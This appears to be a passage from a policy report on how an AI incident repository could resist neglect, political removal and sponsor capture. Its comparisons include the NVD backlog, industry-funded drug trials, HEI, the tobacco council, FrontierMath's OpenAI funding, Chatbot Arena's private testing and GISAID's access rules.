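NIST began to fall behind in enriching vulnerability records early in 2024 and never caught up. NIST (2026) reports that its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But the number of records arriving grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes NIST computer scientist Harold Booth as saying at a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

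On April 15, 2026, exactly a year after MITRE's letter, NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. The new rules work as follows:

- NIST still lists every CVE record but enriches only those that meet its priority criteria. Flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting keep the priority they already had.
- It labels the rest "lowest priority" and does not schedule them.
- It moved the whole backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, to revisit if resources allow.
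- It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one.
- It re-examines a changed record only if it learns that the change matters.

Users can email to ask for exceptions. That helps a company whose security team notices the gap, but it probably does little for a small hospital whose software reads the database automatically.

The change to severity scores raises a question of neutrality as well as quality, because the numbering authority is often the company that made the product. NIST used to score every flaw as well, but now the company's own rating will usually be the only one unless somebody asks for another. NIST's explanation that scoring twice wasted effort is reasonable, and no evidence has emerged that vendors asked for the change. But outsiders now have less chance of spotting a vendor that consistently rates its own flaws as mild.

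In August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should modernize the National Vulnerability Database for AI-assisted research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes to the wider CVE system in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. For now the triage remains in place. More than 100,000 records had been published in 2026 by mid-November, and at its record 2025 pace NIST could enrich only about four in ten of them.

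When CVE nearly closed, protests, a rival foundation and an extension followed within about a day. The NVD has been declining for more than two years without a similar remedy. An empty field in a record is less noticeable than a missing website because it affects only the people who need that field. Studies that count dead databases, like those in biology, would have classed the NVD as alive throughout its decline.

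### Health pages and disaster costs

In early 2025, officials removed material from the US government's health websites because of its content, whereas nobody seems to have wanted CVE or the NVD to fail. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, took down pages and datasets at the end of January to comply with President Trump's order against "gender ideology". The removed material included a long-running survey of teenagers' health and behavior.

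Doctors for America, a physicians' group, sued, arguing that the agencies had given no proper reasons and had skipped the notice federal law requires before they withdraw important public information. On February 11, 2025, Judge John Bates ordered the agencies to put the pages back temporarily, and in July he ruled against the removals. The agencies restored pages but added notices saying the administration rejected some of the content.

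Recovery was possible for two reasons. The US government holds no domestic copyright in most federal documents and data, so the public can use them for free, and libraries and volunteers could copy the files without asking permission. People who relied on the pages could also sue the publisher because it was a government agency. Users of the AI Incident Database would probably have no such claim if its operator deleted a record.

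Copies preserved past answers from the survey of teenagers, but no volunteer group could send questionnaires to thousands of schools for the next round. A doctor who found an old guideline in an archive also couldn't tell whether the CDC still endorsed it.

Valencia (2025), in *Decentralized databases in biomedical research*, used the CDC's removals to argue for databases spread over several institutions. He describes several arrangements, which differ in how well they would resist a hostile government. The European Genome-Phenome Archive keeps full copies of its data at two sites, so one could keep serving it if the other closed. Europe PMC builds on a US archive of medical papers and would have less material if that archive shrank. UniProt divides its curation among several institutions, which is probably the most useful arrangement for a harm repository because trained editors outside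 the affected country could keep adding records. Valencia concedes that shared control needs money and clear rules about who decides. His article is a commentary and doesn't measure whether distributed databases last longer.

In May 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather agency, announced that it would stop updating its database of storms, fires and other disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in damage. It cited changing priorities and staffing, and kept the records from 1980 to 2024 available. Critics said the aim was to play down the costs of climate change, which is plausible under the Trump administration but hard to prove from the announcement.

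The nonprofit Climate Central hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had led NOAA's database of disaster costs, and relaunched the database in October 2025. Smith knew how to produce new records comparable to the old ones, which would have been of limited use without that knowledge. Estimating a disaster's cost requires combining insurance claims, crop losses and government payments, and correcting for uninsured damage, using the same method every year. Some of the insurance data come from private companies, so a successor also needed their cooperation.

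The database lost its official status when it moved from NOAA to Climate Central. A senator who dislikes the totals can now dismiss them as the work of a campaigning charity, even if Climate Central follows the old method faithfully. The database also now depends on the nonprofit's money instead of the government's, and Climate Central must divide that money between the database and its other projects.

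### Neglect, removal and a change of scope

These cases involve three risks of relying on a state. The first is budget neglect, where the government still wants the database but pays late, or pays too little as the work grows. The second is political removal, where officials take down or alter records because of their content. The third is a quiet change of scope, where the database keeps its name but its operator stops doing part of the job.

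| Risk | Cases | What outsiders may notice | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget neglect | CVE in April 2025, the NVD's backlog from 2024 | A contract close to expiry with no successor, or a growing queue | A reserve, a second funder and a published contract |
| Political removal | The CDC's health pages | Many pages on one subject vanish or change together | Copies abroad, and legal duties that users can enforce |
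| Quiet change of scope | The NVD's rules of 2026, NOAA's disaster database | New status labels, empty fields or a final year of data | Dated versions of the rules, and staff who can move to a new operator |

These categories overlap. The NVD was first neglected, and then its scope changed when NIST gave up on the backlog. That change was quiet only in the sense that a casual visitor would notice little, because NIST announced its rules openly and explained them in some detail. NOAA's decision may have been a political removal carried out in the mildest way available.

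Distinguishing the risks is still useful because their remedies differ. A full copy on a server in Switzerland would not have reduced NIST's backlog. A large financial reserve wouldn't protect records from an official with the authority to delete them. A second funder helps against neglect only if its money can reach the staff without passing through the first funder, as FlyBase's British team found.

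Quiet changes of scope are probably the most likely risk for an official AI harm database. Limiting the database to "critical" incidents would sound like good management, and might even be so as the number of reports grows, whereas deleting an embarrassing incident would cause a scandal if anyone noticed. Outsiders could judge the change only if they had the old rules, the new rules, and a sample of the incidents the new rules exclude.

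### What governments do well

Government money can still be a reasonable choice. CISA says that it and its parent department have kept CVE running without a lapse for more than 26 years. The agency is judging its own record, but few of the biological databases counted earlier lasted as long. The near miss in April 2025 attracted so much attention partly because the service had been so dependable.

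Governments can also pay sums that few others would. If the $40 million award is close to a typical year's cost for MITRE's work, an endowment that spent 4% a year would need about $1 billion to replace it. Thirty subscribers would have to pay more than $1.3 million each. CVE has enough users to split the cost into smaller shares, but that would bring back the free rider problem, which taxes avoid.

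Governments also have legal powers that nonprofits lack. In June 2026 CISA issued a directive on how federal agencies must set deadlines for fixing flaws. A nonprofit could publish the same advice, but agencies would not have to follow it. Governments can also require companies to report failures that journalists would not hear about. CISA compares software with cars, aircraft, drugs and medical devices, where the public already expects a government to hold someone accountable.

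CISA's strongest argument is that a private steward could face "contribution-driven influence" from whoever pays for it. The obvious donors to an independent CVE are large software companies, and one of the foundation's three officers represented Microsoft on the CVE Board. This doesn't show that the foundation would have favored Microsoft, and it planned to have many funders to prevent that sort of dependence. But the companies with the most money to give would often be the ones with the most flaws on the list, and government funding keeps their money out of the operator's budget.

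The weakness in CISA's argument is that governments have interests of their own. Software flaws belong mostly to vendors, so a government can usually publish them without embarrassing itself. AI incidents often involve the government's own decisions, because public agencies use AI to decide who gets benefits, whom to investigate and whom to arrest. A proposed US database of AI flaws would face a conflict of interest whenever a federal agency's own system failed. Outsiders added the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to the AI Incident Database, and the Dutch tax authority probably would not have been quick to report it.

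## Experiments, reviews and case histories: what industry money does

CISA warned that donors could sway a private operator. Medical researchers have been measuring this effect since the mid-1990s. Drug companies fund many of the trials of their own products, and most trial reports name the funder, so researchers can compare results by funding source.

### Sponsored trials favor the sponsor

The best-known comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues (2017), from Cochrane, an organization that reviews and combines the findings of medical studies. The review covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers included more than 8,000 trials.

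| What company-funded studies had more or less often | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results showing that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means favorable results were 27% more common in company-funded studies than in independent ones. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favored the product, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for these results, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

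The usual quality checks didn't reveal the bias. Company-funded studies did as well as the others on randomization and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). A study can pass all these checks and still favor the sponsor because of choices made before or after the study is run. Medical Xpress's *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists some of these choices, such as how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how they "spin" the conclusions. A company can, for example, compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's.

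Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship leads to more favorable results. But nobody assigns funders to trials at random, and companies may drop weak drugs early and pay for trials of the promising ones. The evidence is mixed in surgery, where five studies found the pattern and six did not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*.

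For a repository choosing its funders, it is more useful to compare trials funded only by companies with trials that had mixed funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some company money. Of the 303 funded only by companies, 92% favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of the 106 that also had other funders. The other funders may have insisted on tougher tests, or may have joined trials whose outcomes were less certain. Even 80% is high, though trials with favorable results are probably also cited more.

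### Readers don't reliably correct for it

Disclosing a sponsor protects readers only if they take it into account. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether 269 US internists did. As NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) describes, the doctors read summaries of invented trials of three made-up drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and what its summary disclosed about funding.

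The doctors rightly trusted rigorous trials more. But if a drug company had funded a trial, they had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug, even when the trial was large and well designed. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors' distrust of industry funding worried Kesselheim's team, who thought a trial's rigor should matter more than its funding, as Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports. The later Cochrane review supports the doctors' skepticism, because it found a bias that measures of rigor miss.

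Two other experiments found no such effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials. A third of the doctors saw no funding information, a third saw the company's name, and a third saw both its name and the researchers' financial ties to industry. Compared with no disclosure, naming the company raised average confidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and disclosing both the name and the ties lowered it by 0.4. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a big effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious drug about equally credible whether or not they saw that industry had funded it.

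Unlike the French doctors, the American doctors knew that the study was about funding disclosures. That may explain much of the difference, since knowing this probably made them read the funding line carefully. The French doctors who saw no funding line may also have assumed that a company had paid.

People who look up an incident in an AI harm repository are more like the French doctors, because they come for a particular event and few will check who sponsors the site. A public list of funders is still worth having because researchers and journalists can use it to look for bias, but it won't help ordinary readers much.

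### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Social media research is a closer parallel to AI than drug trials are, because the companies under study control much of the data. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026). They looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

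They found such a tie in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Medical researchers may do better. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies*, which looked at research on treatments for inflammatory bowel disease, found that 77% of authors with relevant payments disclosed them fully. The disclosure figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 20% is a share of papers and the 77% is a share of authors.

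About a third of the social media papers with an academic editor were handled by an editor with recent industry ties, and the published papers disclosed none of those ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that editors with industry ties handled papers by their own current or recent co-authors in 11% of cases. They found no independent editor who did so. A repository that relies on outside experts to settle disputed records could have the same problem if the most experienced experts have all worked with the big developers.

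The definition of a tie is so broad that a study of X counts if one author recently wrote a paper with somebody at Microsoft, which does not prove bias. But the search also missed many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public sources revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

The audit also found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether money changed what researchers studied or went to people who already preferred the safer topic. They also didn't test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. But a company has little need to dispute findings if few researchers study the questions that could embarrass it.

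### How much of this applies to a database

The 27% figure itself doesn't apply to AI incident repositories. A drug company usually pays for a study of its own product, while a repository's sponsor pays for records about its competitors as well as itself. A trial also produces one main result that can decide whether a drug succeeds, and a single incident record rarely matters that much to a large developer.

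The ways of influencing a trial's outcome do carry over to incident databases. A trial's research question corresponds to a database's inclusion rules, and selective reporting corresponds to leaving out certain incidents. Spin could appear in titles and summaries. Lundh found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. A simple check for a similar problem would be to compare the database's summaries with the news reports behind them and see whether the wording is gentler for sponsors.

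Such a check needs a fair number of records. Suppose half of the summaries about other companies are mild, and sponsors get mild ones 27% more often. An auditor would need about 200 records on sponsors and 200 on other companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A repository of well over a thousand incidents might have enough records if it had a few large sponsors, but probably not if its only sponsor were a small start-up.

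Even a careful comparison of records would not reveal a rule that favors the whole industry. Influence over which topics are covered is harder to detect than softened records, so who sets the rules matters at least as much as who writes the entries.

### The Health Effects Institute: funders with opposing interests

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a US nonprofit that pays for research on air pollution and health. It has operated since 1980 with money from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle makers that the EPA regulates. HEI has funded more than 390 projects, according to its *About HEI* page.

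Both sides could gain from influencing its research, so HEI separates them from the science at several points. Health Effects Institute's *HEI's Research and Review Processes* and Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* describe the procedure:

1. Sponsors and others help to shape a five-year research plan, and sponsors may comment on draft calls for applications.
2. Outside experts assess the applications. A Research Committee then recommends studies, and the board of directors gives final approval.
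3. The Research Committee follows each study until the final report arrives, and then its role ends.
4. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
5. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, whether the findings are positive or negative.

People who work for a sponsor can't sit on either committee, but they may join laboratory visits, advise on new technologies and act as outside reviewers of special reports if they have unique expertise. HEI's 2025 list of reviewers for its energy program includes people from ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, both of which help fund HEI.

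The hardest test of HEI's structure was the dispute over the Harvard Six Cities Study, which followed 8,111 people and linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. The researchers refused to release the participants' confidential health data, and critics in Congress called the study "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. In 1997 the EPA based new air standards on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned whether the results were reliable.

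HEI arranged for outsiders to check both studies. According to HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, a team led by Daniel Krewski first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. The team then tested whether the results held up under different statistical models and after accounting for other possible causes of death. The reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the original findings, but it also found that the risk from pollution was lower among better-educated people and that sulfur dioxide was associated with deaths too.

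The vehicle makers had thus helped pay for an organization whose work strengthened the case for stricter air standards. This is better evidence of the organization's independence than any policy document, but it is only one case, and the EPA, the other main funder, had good reason to welcome the result. A finding that embarrassed both funders would have been a harder test.

The reanalysis also shows how to check confidential records without publishing them. A repository that holds private incident files could let an independent team audit a sample in the same way.

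HEI's finances are weaker than its reputation. Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives these figures for years ending in June:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Total income | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |
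| Total spending | $15.2 million | $15.7 million |
| Net assets at year's end | $8.4 million | $5.9 million |

The EPA's grants for HEI's original program fell by almost half, but its energy contracts with HEI more than doubled, so the agency's total payments rose by about 10%. But HEI can't necessarily spend money from an oil and gas contract on a study of diesel exhaust. HEI describes its government and industry funding as balanced, which is roughly true of its total income, with 56% from the EPA and 40% from industry.

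Relying on two opposing interests protects HEI from capture, but it concentrates HEI's funding and does little to help it survive. If all the companies count as one funder, HEI's funder concentration is about 0.47, close to that of an organization with two equal funders. HEI has only about $2.1 million in net assets without donor restrictions, enough to replace the EPA's money for a little over three months, and it has run a deficit of more than $2 million two years in a row.

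### The Council for Tobacco Research: independent scientists, one interest

US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. They later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. Its public promise resembled HEI's, in that the industry would provide the money and a board of respected scientists would choose which studies to fund.

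Much of the research was legitimate. The council gave grants to universities, and many of the scientists published freely. But it favored general questions about how cancer develops over direct tests of whether cigarettes cause it, and years of this research let the companies argue that the question was still open. The companies also funded "special projects" outside the normal scientific review, which their lawyers helped choose, often with lawsuits in mind. The council closed under the 1998 settlement between the states and the tobacco companies. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the companies had run a decades-long fraud and that the council had played a part in it.

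On paper, the council's scientific board resembled HEI's Research Committee, but the organizations around them differed. The council's funders all wanted the same answer, while HEI's main funders often want different ones. The council also had a second way to award money that bypassed its scientists, and it had no counterpart to HEI's Review Committee, which publishes a critique of each study.

A group of AI developers could repeat the tobacco council's approach by funding excellent research on how users misuse chatbots and none on how the products encourage that misuse. An independent advisory board would protect the quality of the research but would not stop the developers from choosing its subjects.

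### Section 6(b): a manufacturer's say before publication

Companies can also use legal rights to influence what the public is told, without giving money. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission collects reports of injuries from household products. Section 6(b) of the 1972 Consumer Product Safety Act limits what the commission can publish about a manufacturer the public could identify.

The agency must first send the company a summary of the information and normally allow at least 15 days for comments. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair. If the agency still wants to publish after the company objects, it must notify the company, which can ask a court to block publication. The rules are stricter for hazard reports that manufacturers must file, which the agency generally can't release unless the company agrees, formal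 action has begun or the agency finds that public health requires it.

There are reasonable arguments for such a law. An injury report may name the wrong model or attribute to a product an injury caused by reckless use. A mistaken government warning may ruin a small manufacturer even if it is later corrected. Companies may also tell the agency more if they don't expect their reports to appear in the news the next day.

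The main argument against Section 6(b) is that people can get hurt while the agency and the company discuss the wording. The best-known example is Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies. In 2019 the agency accidentally gave Consumer Reports data that identified the product. The magazine linked it to 32 infant deaths, and within days Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers. The agency had already known of many of the deaths. Section 6(b) made it easier for the agency to stay silent, but it wasn't the only reason, since the agency could have moved faster under the law.

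Congress set different rules for reports from the public in a 2008 law, under which the agency opened SaferProducts.gov, a database where consumers and others can report harm. The manufacturer gets a copy of the report and can publish a reply beside it or argue that it contains a serious error. But the agency must normally publish the report within ten business days of sending it to the company, so the company can't stop publication just by continuing to object.

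Even so, a court can keep a report out of the database. One company sued anonymously to block a report, and in 2012 a federal judge ruled in its favor and sealed much of the case. An appeals court later unsealed the files, but the report stayed out.

Nobody seems to have measured whether section 6(b) makes published information more accurate, or how many injuries occur during the delay. SaferProducts.gov is the better model for an AI harm repository, mainly because its costs are predictable. An operator could give a named developer ten days to reply, publish on the eleventh and correct mistakes afterward. A private nonprofit would still need insurance or legal help, because it lacks a government agency's protection from lawsuits.

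### FrontierMath: the sponsor had the answers

There have already been disputes over industry funding of AI benchmarks, which are shared tests of what models can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on it, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Most people who read about the result didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test.

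Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see nearly all of them and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got only shortly before the o3 announcement.

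More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes a LessWrong post, according to which the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's involvement and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized.

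Epoch's explanation changed slightly. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder. Epoch later added in a statement that it could have told contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying. Both can be true, but the second makes Epoch more responsible for what the contributors didn't know.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test on problems held back from OpenAI. Epoch was preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The publicly released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That result doesn't prove cheating, because the released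 model differed from the one OpenAI had tested and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

Epoch promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsors and data access from the start. This fixes the secrecy but not the question of who owns the data, which may matter more for an incident database. If a developer owned the records, a new operator couldn't publish them without its consent, even if everyone had disclosed the contract. The set of withheld solutions is a better safeguard because it works even if nobody trusts the sponsor.

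### Chatbot Arena: equal rules and unequal chances

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models using votes from visitors, who ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that large developers had unfair advantages in this apparently neutral ranking.

Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved each score up or down by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually correct any part of the score due to luck, but only after the launch and its news coverage.

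Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received about 30%. More data helps a developer learn what voters like. Some of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

The operators replied that the study contained errors, that in 2024 they had published their policy on testing unreleased models, and that any developer could submit more models. They argued that one company's decision to run more tests didn't make the site unfair to a company that ran fewer.

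That defense has some force, but a rule open to everyone can still favor those with the money to use it. An incident repository could have the same problem with appeals. If any company may contest a record as often as it likes, a developer with fifty lawyers will get more records softened than a start-up with none, even if the editors treat each appeal fairly. Limiting the number of appeals and logging them publicly would reduce this advantage.

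### CrowdTangle: the owner closed the window

CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought it in 2016 and ran it as a free tool. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, began using it to publish daily lists of the most popular link posts on Facebook, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Facebook's executives disliked the impression the lists gave and argued that they measured reactions and comments, not how many people saw a post.

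Meta broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped accepting new users in 2022 and closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, contains some information that CrowdTangle lacked, including how often people viewed a post. But researchers have to apply for access, and most news organizations don't qualify.

Facebook's complaint about the popularity lists was partly fair, and a better tool for academics has some value. But the company under scrutiny decided who could examine it and when CrowdTangle would shut down. Users couldn't take over CrowdTangle because its value came from live data that only Meta could provide. A harm repository that draws on public news is less exposed to this risk than one that relies on developers' logs. Any agreement to receive logs should therefore guarantee the supply for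 several years and let the operator keep what it has already received.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-supported safeguard is an independent check that the funder can't control. The Cochrane review shows why this is needed, since ordinary quality checks missed the bias in company-funded studies. The Six Cities reanalysis shows that such a check can test disputed findings without making confidential data public, although it didn't end the political fight over the study. Withholding test solutions applies the same idea with few resources. A repository could ask outsiders to classify a random sample of incidents with the company names hidden. It may be impossible to hide the names completely in famous cases, but these are a minority of incidents.

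The evidence for mixing funders whose interests conflict is weaker. The difference between 92% and 80% in the much-cited drug trials is encouraging but may have other causes. The contrast between HEI and the tobacco council is also consistent with a benefit from mixing funders, but two organizations can't prove it. A repository that takes money from developers might also seek funding from insurers, hospitals and public agencies, because five competing developers would not provide the same balance.

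Disclosure is necessary but overrated. Readers react to it inconsistently, and in the social media audit, fewer than half of the papers with industry ties disclosed them. Disclosure works better when someone other than the person with the conflict checks the declarations. A database operator could also publish its contracts instead of only a list of logos. The contracts would show who owns the data and who sees it early.

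Separating funders from individual decisions is sensible, and HEI's record supports it, but nobody has compared similar organizations with and without it. Advisory boards of eminent scientists and conflict-of-interest policies that rely on self-reporting are mostly customary, and the tobacco council had such a board for decades. These measures cost little and probably do some good, but a repository shouldn't offer them as proof that its sponsors have no influence.

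## Comparing access rules: open archives, controlled sharing and confidential reports

OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath determined who could see the problems as well as who paid for them. A company that can't change a record may still influence who reads it, so access rules matter for capture too. Biologists and aviation officials have used three designs long enough to compare them. The international DNA archives let anyone copy everything. GISAID, a platform for virus genomes, gives access to registered users who accept its terms. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential reports and publishes some of them without names.

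| | DNA archives | GISAID | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read | Anyone, anonymously | Identified users who sign an agreement | Anyone, but only selected reports with identities removed |
| Who may refuse | The archives reject badly formed submissions but don't vet readers | GISAID can suspend or end a user's access | NASA keeps identities from everyone, including the regulator that pays for the system |
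| Who can appeal | Readers rarely need to, and a committee of the archives settles disputes | Users can go to GISAID's own Compliance Board or to arbitration | Nobody can recover a name that NASA no longer has |

### Open archives: free to copy, lightly checked

The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC) links GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan (DDBJ). According to DDBJ's *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC)*, the members exchange their records and release them without restrictive licenses.

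*INSDC Policy* (Brunak, Danchin and colleagues, 2002) sets out the archives' basic policy in five short points, written after a public fight over private ownership of the human genome. Anyone may read, criticize and redistribute the records, and the archives charge no license fee. Each record has a permanent accession number. If a record turns out to be wrong, the archives may drop it from the next release, but readers can still find it by its number. Similarly, under ENA's *Data Availability Policy*, if owners forgot to ask for confidentiality, staff remove the data from search tools where they can, but anyone with the number can still open the record.

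In an AI harm repository, a rule like this would stop a company from getting a record quietly removed, but it would also preserve a false statement about a private person. A sensible exception would be to delete the personal details, keep the record number, and add a dated notice explaining the removal.

The INSDC's checking rules would suit a harm repository less well. The archives check formats and do limited editing, but they leave accuracy to whoever submitted the data. Other scientists can often notice an error by sequencing a similar sample, but nobody can rerun a conversation between a chatbot and a teenager. A harm repository therefore needs editors who examine the evidence before publication.

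The archives ran on an informal agreement for decades. Kodama, O'Cathail and colleagues (2026), in *The INSDC specifications*, report that the three founders signed a formal arrangement only in 2023, partly so that new members could join. The founders have since agreed on minimum standards for each type of data, but the committee meant to represent outside stakeholders took no part in writing them. Think Global Health's *To finish the pandemic agreement, WHO needs a trustworthy viral database* describes a "near-total lack of governance". That seems too harsh given the 2023 arrangement, although outsiders still have little say. The article also warns that governments could cut the archives' funding, manipulate data or block access in a political dispute. Having partners on three continents makes this harder, as it does for the Protein Data Bank.

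### Why virus researchers wanted a login

Open archives work only if people are willing to deposit data in them, and many flu researchers were not. *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland‐Merrett, 2017) draws on more than 20 interviews to explain why. Scientists feared that rivals would publish papers on their data before they could. Governments worried about being blamed for an outbreak, and about helping to develop vaccines that their own people couldn't afford. Indonesia, which then had the most human cases of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sharing virus samples in December 2006. For a time, the World Health Organization (WHO) couldn't fully track how the virus was changing.

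GISAID was an attempt to reassure both groups. Its organizers spent 18 months working out an access agreement with health authorities, flu researchers and commercial developers, according to GISAID's *Database Access Agreement*, and opened the database in May 2008. The flu agreement published by GISAID (2011) contains these terms:

- Users identify themselves, and GISAID may show their names and employers to other users.
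- They credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced a sample, and make their best efforts to involve the laboratory that collected it in the research.
- They don't pass data to anyone who hasn't signed, or use it in connection with another flu sequence database.
- Depositors keep their rights in the data but can't stop a rival from signing up.
- GISAID can suspend access without notice, and can end the agreement for any reason or none with thirty days' notice.
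- Arbitrators in Germany settle disputes with users.

Depositors responded well to GISAID's terms. GISAID (2026) counts about 22.7 million submissions, including flu, Covid and several other viruses. In a separate chart, GISAID (2026) reports that the average country shares 90% of its Covid sequences only through GISAID. This figure seems to give each of 222 countries and territories equal weight, so one with a few hundred sequences counts as much as the United States. It therefore doesn't mean that the open archives lack 90% of all sequences, but it does suggest that many smaller contributors prefer GISAID's terms.

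During the pandemic, some scientists called for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data. The virologist Marie-Paule Kieny objected that they were mostly from rich countries and had not understood what it takes for poorer countries to share at all, according to Nature's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*. AI harm repositories have a similar problem with hospitals, schools and companies that hold evidence but won't publish it.

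### When GISAID cuts off a user

Complaints about GISAID concern how it uses its power to refuse access. In Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021), a dozen scientists described an opaque process for getting access, unexplained interruptions, and angry phone calls or legal letters about resharing data. For *Control Issues* (2023), the magazine interviewed more than 70 people, including several virologists who said they had lost their data stream after mildly criticizing GISAID. The association behind the platform had no duty to publish accounts, and members of its scientific council reported that the council rarely met. Some researchers spoke anonymously because they feared losing access, so the true number of complaints is hard to judge from outside.

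In March 2023, GISAID suspended a group of scientists who had published a report on the origin of Covid using its data. Its notice (GISAID, 2023) cited complaints that they had broken the access agreement. GISAID had not finished its investigation when it suspended them. It restored their access a day later as a "show of goodwill", according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025).

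A longer dispute began on October 1, 2025, when GISAID stopped updating a file that it had supplied since early 2020 to Nextstrain, a project that tracks how viruses evolve. Bedford and Neher (2025) report in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that GISAID cited its limited resources and the few downloads of a data package that Nextstrain had prepared for GISAID's own site. They answered that the package was a by-product and that the public dashboard was what mattered. Nextstrain (2025) reported more than 36,000 visitors to the dashboard in seven months. GISAID offered to run part of the analysis and send back the results, but Nextstrain declined because it changes its methods constantly and wanted to keep its work separate from other people's.

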